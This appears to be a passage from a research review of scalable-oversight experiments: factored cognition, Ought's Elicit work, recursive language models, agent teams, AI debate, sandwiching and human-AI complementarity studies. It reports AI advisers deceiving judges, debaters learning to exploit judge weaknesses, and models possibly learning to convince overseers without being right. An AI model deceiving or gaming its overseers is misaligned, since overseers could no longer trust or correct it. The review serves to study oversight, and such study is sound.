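In 2019, while its volunteers were still judging answers, Ought trained GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, to divide questions itself. One question was which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. The system split such questions into simpler ones, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. It answered about 30% of the questions in its dataset correctly.

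Ought also had people show GPT-2 how to estimate quantities. To find the number of cells in a tiny species of frog, for example, one divides the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. There may be several good ways to make an estimate, so a different step isn't necessarily wrong. Still, Ought described the results as weak evidence that training models to divide questions was promising.

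As language models improved, Ought turned to Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them, and its reasons for dividing work changed. Ought (2022) compared two ways to train an AI business adviser. One, which it called outcome-based, rewards decisions that turned out to be profitable. The other, which it called process-based, teaches the adviser to imitate decisions that a supervisor with AI tools judges in advance to be good. Ought argued that process-based systems could help with long-range forecasts and policy, where outcomes arrive too late to learn from, and would have less opportunity to game a measure of success. This argument could be right even if dividing work never took anyone beyond the best human experts.

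*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used this approach in Elicit. A developer started with a simple division of the task, compared the results with known correct answers, found the step that had failed, and divided or rewrote it. The baseline was Elicit's existing method, which picked the paragraph of a paper that looked most relevant and had a language model answer from it.

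For papers on medical trials, accuracy at describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy at reporting how well participants had kept to their treatment rose from 53% to 70%. Accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. The placebo result comes from only 20 cases, so the number of correct descriptions rose from 5 to 13.

The developers had also tried to copy how a careful reader decides whether a trial used a placebo. Their program listed the groups in the trial, described each one and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. Accuracy on this question rose from 71% to 98%, but almost all of the gain came from asking the same question about every paragraph and pooling the answers, and almost none from the reasoning about groups. A simple keyword search scored 94%. On the harder task of describing the placebo, the keyword search scored only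 10%, so dividing the work did achieve something there that a simple search couldn't.

In all these cases human developers decided how to divide the work, and they had the correct answers to check their design against. Reppert and colleagues hoped that models would eventually divide the work themselves. They also predicted that, without better tools, training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision" in performance. Elicit became a separate company in 2023, and Ought seems never to have returned to its experiments with groups of people.

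### A million moves without an error

The most extreme division of work so far gives each worker a single move in a puzzle. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player transfers a stack of disks between pegs, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs and 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, which require at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more.

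Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and this rule:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

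The model replied with a move and the resulting position, which became the starting point for the next move. For each move, the system collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, errors are independent, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the correct one wins with probability

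1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one reply in 1,000 were wrong, roughly the rate for short replies in the experiment, a system that used a single reply per move would have practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring each chosen move to lead by two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move. The actual system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

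The model's errors were independent enough for voting to work. When the researchers ran it twice on the same 10,000 sampled positions, no position produced an error both times. But one move needed 18 votes, because in many replies the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If it had made that mistake in most replies, voting would have selected the wrong move.

The researchers supplied the rule and defined each step as one move, to separate what they call execution from insight, which includes finding a strategy. They also report that models most often suggest this rule when nobody gives them one, although the puzzle is famous and its solutions are easy to find in print. The experiment resembles Turing's relay of clerks, with language models as the clerks. It shows that unreliable workers can carry out a very long procedure, but it does not show whether they could discover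 one that nobody had taught them.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model split up the task itself. GPT-4.1 mini had to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and say how to combine the results, then do the same with each part. Separate calls to the model voted on how to split the problems as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with six digits. However, multiplication is a task that children learn to break into simpler parts at school.

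### Models that write their own division

*Recursive language models* are systems in which a model hands parts of a problem to copies of itself or to other models. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the arrangement as a stack of separate working texts. At each step the model reads only the current text, and only the answer goes back to the level above. Workers in Ought's Patchwork program worked under almost the same limits.

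*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a division of this kind. If each working text can hold S symbols, the system can carry out computations that take a number of steps exponential in S. A model that keeps everything in one text would need a text of exponential length. Like the theorems about HCH, this proof shows that a division exists but not that a model would find it.

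In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested whether current models can find good ways to divide a task. They stored a long text outside the model and gave the model the text's length. The model then wrote code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other models. It had general instructions for this method but chose the pieces itself. In the main tests with one level of helpers, GPT-5 divided the work and the cheaper GPT-5-mini did the smaller jobs.

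The largest gain was on questions that asked for every pair of entries in a long list that met some condition. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, although it could read the whole list at once. When it could write code but not call other models, it scored 43.9. With one, two and three levels of calls, it scored 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0. Christiano hoped to see this pattern in groups of people. But the test had only 20 questions, and the hard part was keeping track of a huge number of pairs, each of which was easy to judge.

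Other comparisons were less favourable to recursion. On questions that required searching 1,000 documents, the recursive system scored at most 92, while OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant, scored 94 when it could read the documents from a file. Much of the benefit on these questions seems to come from keeping the text outside the model, as the expert in Christiano's claim keeps notes on paper.

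Extra levels sometimes made a weaker model worse. On questions about large collections of code, Qwen3-Coder scored 66 without calling other models, and 56, 54 and 44 with one, two and three levels of calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to faulty code, since each new level gives the model more chances to write some. But on the document questions, the same model improved from 46 to about 69. These mixed results fit Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold that varies with the task.

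Another of their experiments comes closer than any other here to testing Wentworth's objection. They used a set of long reasoning problems and compared GPT-5.2 working alone, GPT-5.2 dividing the problems in its own way, and GPT-5.2 with hints from the researchers about how to divide them:

| Subject | Alone | Own division | Division with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
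| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it divided the problems itself than when it didn't divide them. With hints, dividing helped in every subject. So the problems could be divided, and the model could do the pieces, but in those two subjects it usually failed to find the right pieces by itself. The gains in chess and logic are hard to interpret, because a model that can run code can write a program to search possible moves, which may have helped more than dividing the reasoning.

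Models can learn to divide tasks better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a much larger model dividing unrelated tasks, and the small model's scores in the recursive set-up rose by a median of 28%. The skill carried over to new kinds of task, but the small model learned it from a stronger teacher, and no stronger teacher is available in Christiano's plan.

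### When a team does worse than one

Agents are AI systems that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search. Developers often have several agents share a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents that had the same tools and total computing budget. The researchers tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In some teams, a coordinator handed out the work. In others, the agents discussed the task as equals, combined discussion with a coordinator, or worked separately and pooled their results. The researchers chose how the teams were organised, and the models divided the individual tasks.

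| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3%. Financial questions are naturally easy to divide, because one agent can study the news about a merger, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combines their findings.

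In the Minecraft tests, an agent has to craft objects in the right order. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes no time, and another to check the supplies, which everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the agents' messages to each other used up part of the budget.

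Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent seems to depend more on how easily the work divides than on how well the single agent does alone. Kim and colleagues found that teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. But that can't fully explain why adding a coordinator and helpers raised the score in financial analysis to 63.1% and lowered it in command-line work to 27.8%, since single agents did almost equally well at both.

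Because the budgets were equal, these experiments tested efficiency, which Christiano's claim doesn't require. In 2018 he and his colleagues wrote that if ten copies working together did only 10% better than one, the improvement would still be enough to train on. The copies could also take turns, which suits tasks where each step depends on the last. A team that loses on an equal budget might win on a larger one. These results are therefore weak evidence of what teams could eventually achieve, but they show that dividing a task by default can waste a lot of effort.

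The teams in this study were also small, with at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a November study of web development, examines a much wider range of team sizes. Its title refers to Frederick Brooks's argument that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Reviewing earlier work, it lists three explanations for why larger groups of agents had shown limits: the agents repeat each other's work, lack diversity, and spend more effort on coordination. A bigger budget can cover the coordination, but it can't supply diversity if every new agent is a copy of the same model. HCH had the same weakness in Hall's account of why science succeeds.

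### Training the whole model instead

While researchers were improving ways of dividing work, developers made models more capable by training them on whole tasks, and some divisions became unnecessary. GPT-3 had to be given a novel in small pieces, but GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once, which is enough for most novels. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which teams of models lost some of their advantage as models improved, and the strongest single models often beat the teams. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, every kind of team was slightly worse than one agent at repairing software.

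Dividing a task still helps where a single model loses track. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's performance falls as texts get longer, even when they fit within its limit, and that it falls faster on more complex tasks. Part of the advantage of whole-task training is that it needs less human labelling. In a study of mathematical word problems described by Reppert and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on each step improved the reasoning but took more labelling than feedback on the final answer.

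None of this refutes Christiano's claim, because he never required the trained model to keep the tree's structure. But whole-task training works best when someone can score the result, and he wanted to divide the work on questions where nobody can. Nearly all the experiments with machines used questions with known answers, because the researchers had to measure success. The book summaries came closest to the intended use, because the people who trained the model hadn't read the books, although others had to read them for the final test.

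### From machines to people

A person could do the work of any single model call in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. The instructions fit on a page, and a move takes perhaps a minute. With three votes per move, the whole task would take about 52,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work for one person. The machines' success in this experiment carries over to people, but nobody doubted that people could follow such instructions.

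Results from machine workers carry over less well to people when a small job draws on what a model learned in training. A person with no financial training might not be able to answer a question about one paragraph of a company's accounts in ten minutes, even if the question and answer are both short. A system that succeeds shows that the task divides into pieces small enough for that model, but not necessarily for a person. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people who had spent years becoming experts. A model given only one small piece of the task therefore still draws on some of the long experience that, according to Ought's hypothesis, a team can do without.

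Failures by machines are also weak evidence about people. Qwen3-Coder's faulty code is a weakness of one model, and a mathematician might have found better ways to divide the problems that GPT-5.2 divided badly, since the hints show that better ways existed.

Amplifying ability without limit also requires progress over many rounds of dividing problems and training on the results. The 2018 puzzle experiment repeated this process, but a correct program divided the problems. GPT-5's results improved as levels of division were added, but the model itself stayed the same. To test for such progress, researchers could start with a weak model, let it decide how to divide every problem, train it on the results and repeat. They could then see whether it catches up with a much stronger model on problems it couldn't solve at first.

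If the weaker model's scores levelled off far below the stronger model's, however many calls it made, that would suggest a limit for that model and that way of dividing the work. If its scores kept rising on some kind of problem, that would be a good kind to give to a well-trained human team, and researchers would have some reason to expect more rounds to help.

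## Experiments on people judging with AI help

Someone who supervises a model more capable than they are will need help judging its work, and most of that help will come from AI. Since 2022, researchers have measured how well people judge with such help, usually by comparing them with people who have none. For supervision, comparing them with the model alone matters more. If the model would have done better on its own, the person might as well have copied its answer, and their judgment gives developers little they could use to improve the model. People with help therefore have to do better than both the model alone and people without help.

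### Between the layperson and the expert

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability falls between that of most people and that of experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique that doesn't involve consulting the experts or their writing. This puts them in the position everyone would be in with a model better than any expert, except that experts check the results at the end to see whether they succeeded.

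Cotra uses medical advice as an example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, and also on a great deal of debunked research and amateur opinion. Cotra asks whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys took the place of experts. One task used multiple-choice exam questions, from school to professional level. The other used questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, though reading such a story takes 15 to 30.

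| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than either they or the model did alone, partly because they divided up the questions. Some asked whether each of the four possible answers was true or false, clearing the conversation each time to keep the model from sticking to its earlier answers. With the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. They also learned that the model was usually right about historical facts and often wrong about arithmetic.

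The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best participant on each task, because a sandwiching experiment needs people who are worse than the model. Those two participants scored 84% and 89% without the assistant, well above the average for people who used it. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no one could show them if the model knew more than any expert. Even when the four voters' combined confidence was as high as the scale allowed, they were right only 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on questions about stories.

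Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and let the model write the specification. It measures success by how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve.

### What made debate start to work

A person chatting with a model has to notice its mistakes unaided, while in a debate an opponent has a reason to point them out. However, the first trials with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about stories like those Bowman used. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help provided. They did better when they also saw short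 quotations chosen by the writers, but adding the writers' arguments brought no further improvement.

The same team then tested whether judges would do better if they saw each argument answered. It added a round of counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). This drop was not statistically significant.

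A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear gain on questions from the same collection. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

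Michael and colleagues list three changes from the earlier trials. A debate could go on for as long as the judge wanted, so a debater who lied always risked a reply. The judge could ask questions, and could see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. The researchers suspect that people in the earlier trials learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. If so, debate looked better in 2023 partly because judges without it could no longer skim the story.

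Debate also required skilled debaters. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated quotations. It was also worse than people at deceiving judges, who saw through a dishonest GPT-4 adviser 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a dishonest human one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The judges again couldn't see the story, but software marked which quotations from it were genuine.

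| Judges | Debaters or advisers | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges in the third row scored far above their own starting level, but probably not above the model's, since a model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of such questions correctly. Still, they made good use of debaters who were lying half the time, as a supervisor would have to do with a model that might not be honest.

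### Gaps of information and gaps of ability

People who can read these stories at their own pace answer about nine questions in ten correctly. The judges did badly without help because they hadn't seen the text, and the right quotation was often enough to fix that. They lacked information rather than ability. A person who lacks ability could have every relevant document and still be unable to work out the answer or follow someone else's reasoning. Researchers can tell which kind of gap a task involves by giving people the missing material and plenty of time. If people then succeed alone, they only lacked information.

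Ought's game in which judges could read only 650 characters also had an information gap. Researchers like such gaps because they are easy to create and control, and they matter in practice because nobody can read everything that a model reads. Michael's judges saw only 3.5% of the average story, which suggests that debate can save a supervisor a great deal of reading. But Christiano's claim is about ability. When debate closes an information gap, people judge about as well as if they had read the text themselves, which doesn't show that they can do any better than that. Obfuscated arguments are also less of a threat when a quotation can settle a dispute, and Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem with them.

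*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate without the hidden text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One false claim about supersonic aircraft, for example, was that American policy in the 1970s had only encouraged exploratory research into them. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants said which claim they believed, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

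After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. After consultancy, in which people talked to a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects people's mistakes and that consultancy doesn't.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and people who were guessing would on average have moved back towards 50% by guessing again. A final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones did better, with 65.3% of group decisions correct after the debate.

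People with AI help also scored far below the models. Claude Sonnet 4, which is weaker than the debaters, chose correctly about 85% of the time before seeing any debate. Seeing a debate lowered its accuracy to 79% but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. So a developer would have gotten more correct labels for these claims by asking a weaker model than by showing people a debate.

The trial also didn't involve much of a gap in ability. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that its difficulty came from unfamiliar facts. A participant with a search engine could probably have settled many of the questions. Carro and colleagues report that earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, which used AI judges, found debate of little use when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. To test such a gap, a trial with people would need questions that remain hard after participants have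 looked everything up, such as where the flaw is in a long statistical argument.

### Dividing questions between people and models

A person can improve on a model without being better overall, as long as the person is right about some of the questions the model gets wrong and someone can tell which ones. Researchers call this complementarity, and it doesn't happen by default. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do harm when the AI was better. This is a problem for supervision, where the AI will usually be better.

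In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well people and an AI checker could judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. The checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. Across 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for several people voting.

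On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people voting were right 71.3%. The researchers therefore used the people's answers for these sentences and the checker's answers for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tried nine ways of giving people the checker's findings on the uncertain sentences. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the verdict was right and much worse if it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing only the search results and relevant quotations worked best. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the checker was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. A larger group with this kind of help raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

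In this experiment, people did better with help than without it, and combining their judgments with the model's did better than the model alone. The quotations may not account for all of the final two-point gain, because many people in the larger group had taken part before, and practice made a big difference. In a later round of the experiment, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time, and combining their votes with the checker gave 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also picked the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these sentences, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. People without help mainly lacked information. Careful human raters had supplied the correct answers, so people with enough time and skill could already do the task.

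Two studies in 2026 tested whether the approach works on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about long texts, science, reasoning and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and groups of people without special training answered 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence gave 69.3%, which is 0.4 points above the model alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions in general and nothing to identify the ones about deception.

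The researchers then gave people help with the questions on which the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. Most of people's improvement came from questions the model got right.

They also had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answer the ones it was confident about and leave the rest to people. This helped with long stories and with questions that needed several web searches. It made no difference on questions about deception, because the model chose the wrong subtasks. For example, when the question was whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the subtasks were all about gardening, so the people doing them never considered the AI's behaviour. Wentworth's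 objection that the hard part is choosing where to divide a problem applies here too, even though the question was easy to understand.

### Help that hides the model's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a larger study, with 416 people and 3,957 questions that resemble real supervision, such as whether a model is lying or whether a plan for a household robot is dangerous. Groups of three people without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and Sonnet often struggled with different questions, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78.0%. Pairing Sonnet with a Gemini model instead of people would have left less room for improvement, because the two models had more mistakes in common.

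This suggests that people have something to contribute even when they are slightly worse than the model. The difficulty is that help made them more like it. Here is how often groups of people were right, depending on whether Sonnet was:

| | When Sonnet was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With three possible answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. With help, even someone who always knew whom to trust could have scored only about 72%. The list often contained the right answer below a wrong first choice. When this happened in a test of whether models were lying, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they didn't know the order.

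In a second kind of help, Gemini divided the questions into subtasks. To avoid the gardening mistake, it had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. Accuracy rose to 64.5%, about one point above Gemini's own, but people again corrected fewer of the model's errors (21.8% instead of 36.2%). On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly looked over its answers instead of working out their own. The researchers caution that their comparison between groups does not establish that the help caused the differences.

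They also tried 260 combinations of methods for deciding whether to trust the person or the model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

Average accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of amplification. An assistant that gets people to agree with a good model will raise their scores, but training the model on their judgments will improve it little, because those judgments mostly match its own. Amplification depends on how many of the model's mistakes people still catch, and in this study they caught fewer with help.

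### Why one round says little about the next

*Confirmation bias* (2025) explains the hope behind these experiments. If a weaker judge can assess a stronger system accurately, the judge's feedback could make that system even stronger. Iterated amplification depends on repeating this process, but each trial with people measured only one round of judging.

By the next round, the model would have improved and the people might not have. People with help beat the model alone by about ten points in Bowman's experiment in 2022, by less than four in Jain's in 2025, and by 0.4 in Xu's in 2026. The tasks and methods differed too much for this to count as a measured trend, but one would expect the margin to shrink if models improve while people stay the same.

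The kind of mistake judges make also matters. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and judges approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they approve 63 right ones and 9 wrong ones. If developers train a new model that reproduces the approved answers perfectly, it will be right 63 times out of 72, or 87.5% of the time, which would be impressive for one round.

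The result of the second round depends on why judges approved those nine wrong answers. If they made random slips, they will again reject 70% of the wrong answers. But if the nine are answers that convince every judge, they will all be approved again.

| Why judges approve wrong answers | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 70% | 87.5% | 95.5% |
| Some wrong answers convince everyone | 70% | 87.5% | 86.3% |

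The first round looks identical in both cases. In the second case, further training makes the model slightly worse, because judges still reject some right answers and no longer reject any wrong ones.

Training may also teach the model to produce more of the answers that convince everyone. Khan and colleagues found some evidence on this by selecting arguments for persuasiveness. More persuasive arguments from a single adviser made AI judges less accurate. In debates they made judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection. That favours debate, but the researchers chose among a few versions of each argument, and long training could find tricks that selection would miss. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 that trained debaters with AI judges. Wells and colleagues found that the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses,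 while Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced this kind of cheating compared with a standard method.

Raters also change between rounds. Jain and colleagues tested the same checker again with the same pool of raters after the raters had had more practice. Seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate, and the quotations that had helped before no longer made a significant difference. Developers who had settled on quotations after the first experiment would soon have been using a form of help that had stopped working measurably.

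Engels and colleagues came closest to studying repeated rounds, with chains in which each overseen system becomes the next overseer. But AI systems played every part in their games, and they calculated how chains would perform in theory from the results of single contests. They found that a chain has a best number of steps, because adding steps narrows the gap between each overseer and the system it oversees but gives the chain more chances to fail. Their calculation takes the strength of each system as given, so it doesn't show whether judgments from one step would produce a better overseer for the next.

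### An experiment with several rounds

An experiment could test this directly with people as the judges. It would need a subject in which non-experts still fail after several days with good textbooks, but experts can mark the answers. Statistics might work, with problems ranging from school exercises to errors that only a specialist would find. The model should start out worse than the participants and have seen as little of the subject as possible in training. Otherwise, people might only be drawing out what the model had already learned.

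Each round would then have four steps:

1. The model answers a new set of questions, including some that are too hard for any participant alone.
2. Participants judge the answers with help from copies of the same model. They can divide the work, question the copies or have them debate.
3. Developers train the next model on these judgments and nothing else.
4. Experts mark a separate set of answers from the participants and from the new model, and keep the results secret until the last round.

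Keeping the answer key secret matters because Bowman's participants could otherwise use it to learn which methods worked, and people supervising a model better than any expert would have no answer key to learn from.

Two other models would go through the same number of rounds for comparison. One would learn from people who judge without AI help, which would show what the help adds. The other would learn from the experts' judgments, which would show how much a model of that size can learn. If the model trained by people with AI help kept improving after the one trained by people without it had stopped, and approached the one trained by experts, people would have repeatedly used a model's help to produce a better model. Christiano's plan requires this, although a few rounds couldn't show that the process would continue without limit.

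If the model levelled off early while the expert-trained one kept improving, the researchers should bring in new participants and try a different form of help. Renewed progress would mean the first method had been at fault. If several groups and methods all got stuck at the same level, that would be some of the best evidence yet for a ceiling. If participants approved of more and more answers while the experts' marks stayed the same or fell, the model would be learning to convince people instead of learning the subject.

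Every trial described above used questions that people could judge in minutes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no research on how people could keep up with AI systems that write code and run experiments in bulk. A first experiment could still use short questions. Jain's raters judged about 14 sentences an hour with help. At that speed, 10,000 judgments would take about 700 hours, and five rounds of that size would take about 3,600. Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand hours of judging to study a single round. Harder questions would take longer, and experts cost more than online workers, but a large laboratory could afford several times that amount.

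## What large collaborations and AI-written mathematics show

Experiments with human teams have mostly given people minutes or hours for each problem. Outside the laboratory, groups have worked on a single problem for weeks or decades. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians had to catch up with results that no person had found. These cases are observations rather than controlled experiments, but the problems are far harder than an exam question or a film review.

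### A proof in blog comments

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem together in public. He wrote that ideally nobody would have to think very hard, because each person would add only small ideas. Factored cognition has much the same aim.

The first Polymath Project looked for a simpler proof of a theorem about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. The theorem says that once the board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares, even 1%, must complete a line. After 37 days Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded. By then 27 people had posted about 800 comments, or some 170,000 words.

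The participants worked under very different conditions from the people in HCH. Gowers and another regular, Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal. Everyone could read every comment, and the most active participants came back day after day and learned the subject as they went. At 250 words a minute, a newcomer would have needed over 11 hours to read the discussion, as long as 68 turns in Ought's ten-minute relay. Polymath is good evidence that experts who share all their context can combine small ideas, but weak evidence that strangers who share almost none can do the same.

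A later Polymath project suggests that such a group is best at improving methods that individuals have found. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. His argument had several fairly separate stages, so participants could improve one without reworking the others, and they could see from the size of the gap whether a change had helped. They reduced the gap to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then found a different method that gave 600, and Tao independently had much the same idea. The group used the new method to reach 246. This is what we would expect if Wentworth is right that the hard part is choosing where to divide a problem, although one project can't establish that he is.

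### Strangers with a fixed plan

Crowd-work platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk come closer to Ought's rules. An organiser splits a job into small tasks and pays strangers to do them, usually in a fixed sequence called a workflow. This works much less well for writing an encyclopaedia article than for a job like labelling photographs, because the writers' choice of scope determines which facts they need, and the facts they find may change the scope.

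Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied six crowd teams, 22 workers in all, that used workflows for complicated web development projects. The workflows helped people coordinate but often stopped them from changing the plan when something unexpected came up. The researchers concluded that no fixed workflow may be enough for complex work, because such work always requires people to adapt.

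Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, in *Flash Organizations*, likewise argue that workflows of tiny tasks suit a goal only if someone can plan every step in advance. They instead gave strangers roles, teams and managers, and let them reorganise the work as they went. These crowds designed a product, wrote software and produced a game.

A person in the HCH tree who learns something surprising can ask a question that nobody planned, so the failures that Retelny and colleagues saw in fixed workflows don't refute HCH. But the flash organisations had another advantage that factored cognition gives up. A designer who kept the same role for weeks knew what the team was making and got better at the job.

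William Saunders, who later led Ought's study of claims about films, replied in a 2019 post called *HCH is not just Mechanical Turk*. He suggested picturing HCH as workers who carry out a method that other people have prepared with great care, such as an enormous table of answers or a manual for answering questions. A crowd of online workers who each apply common sense isn't enough if the questions have to be very short for safety, because a worker can't see what such a question is for.

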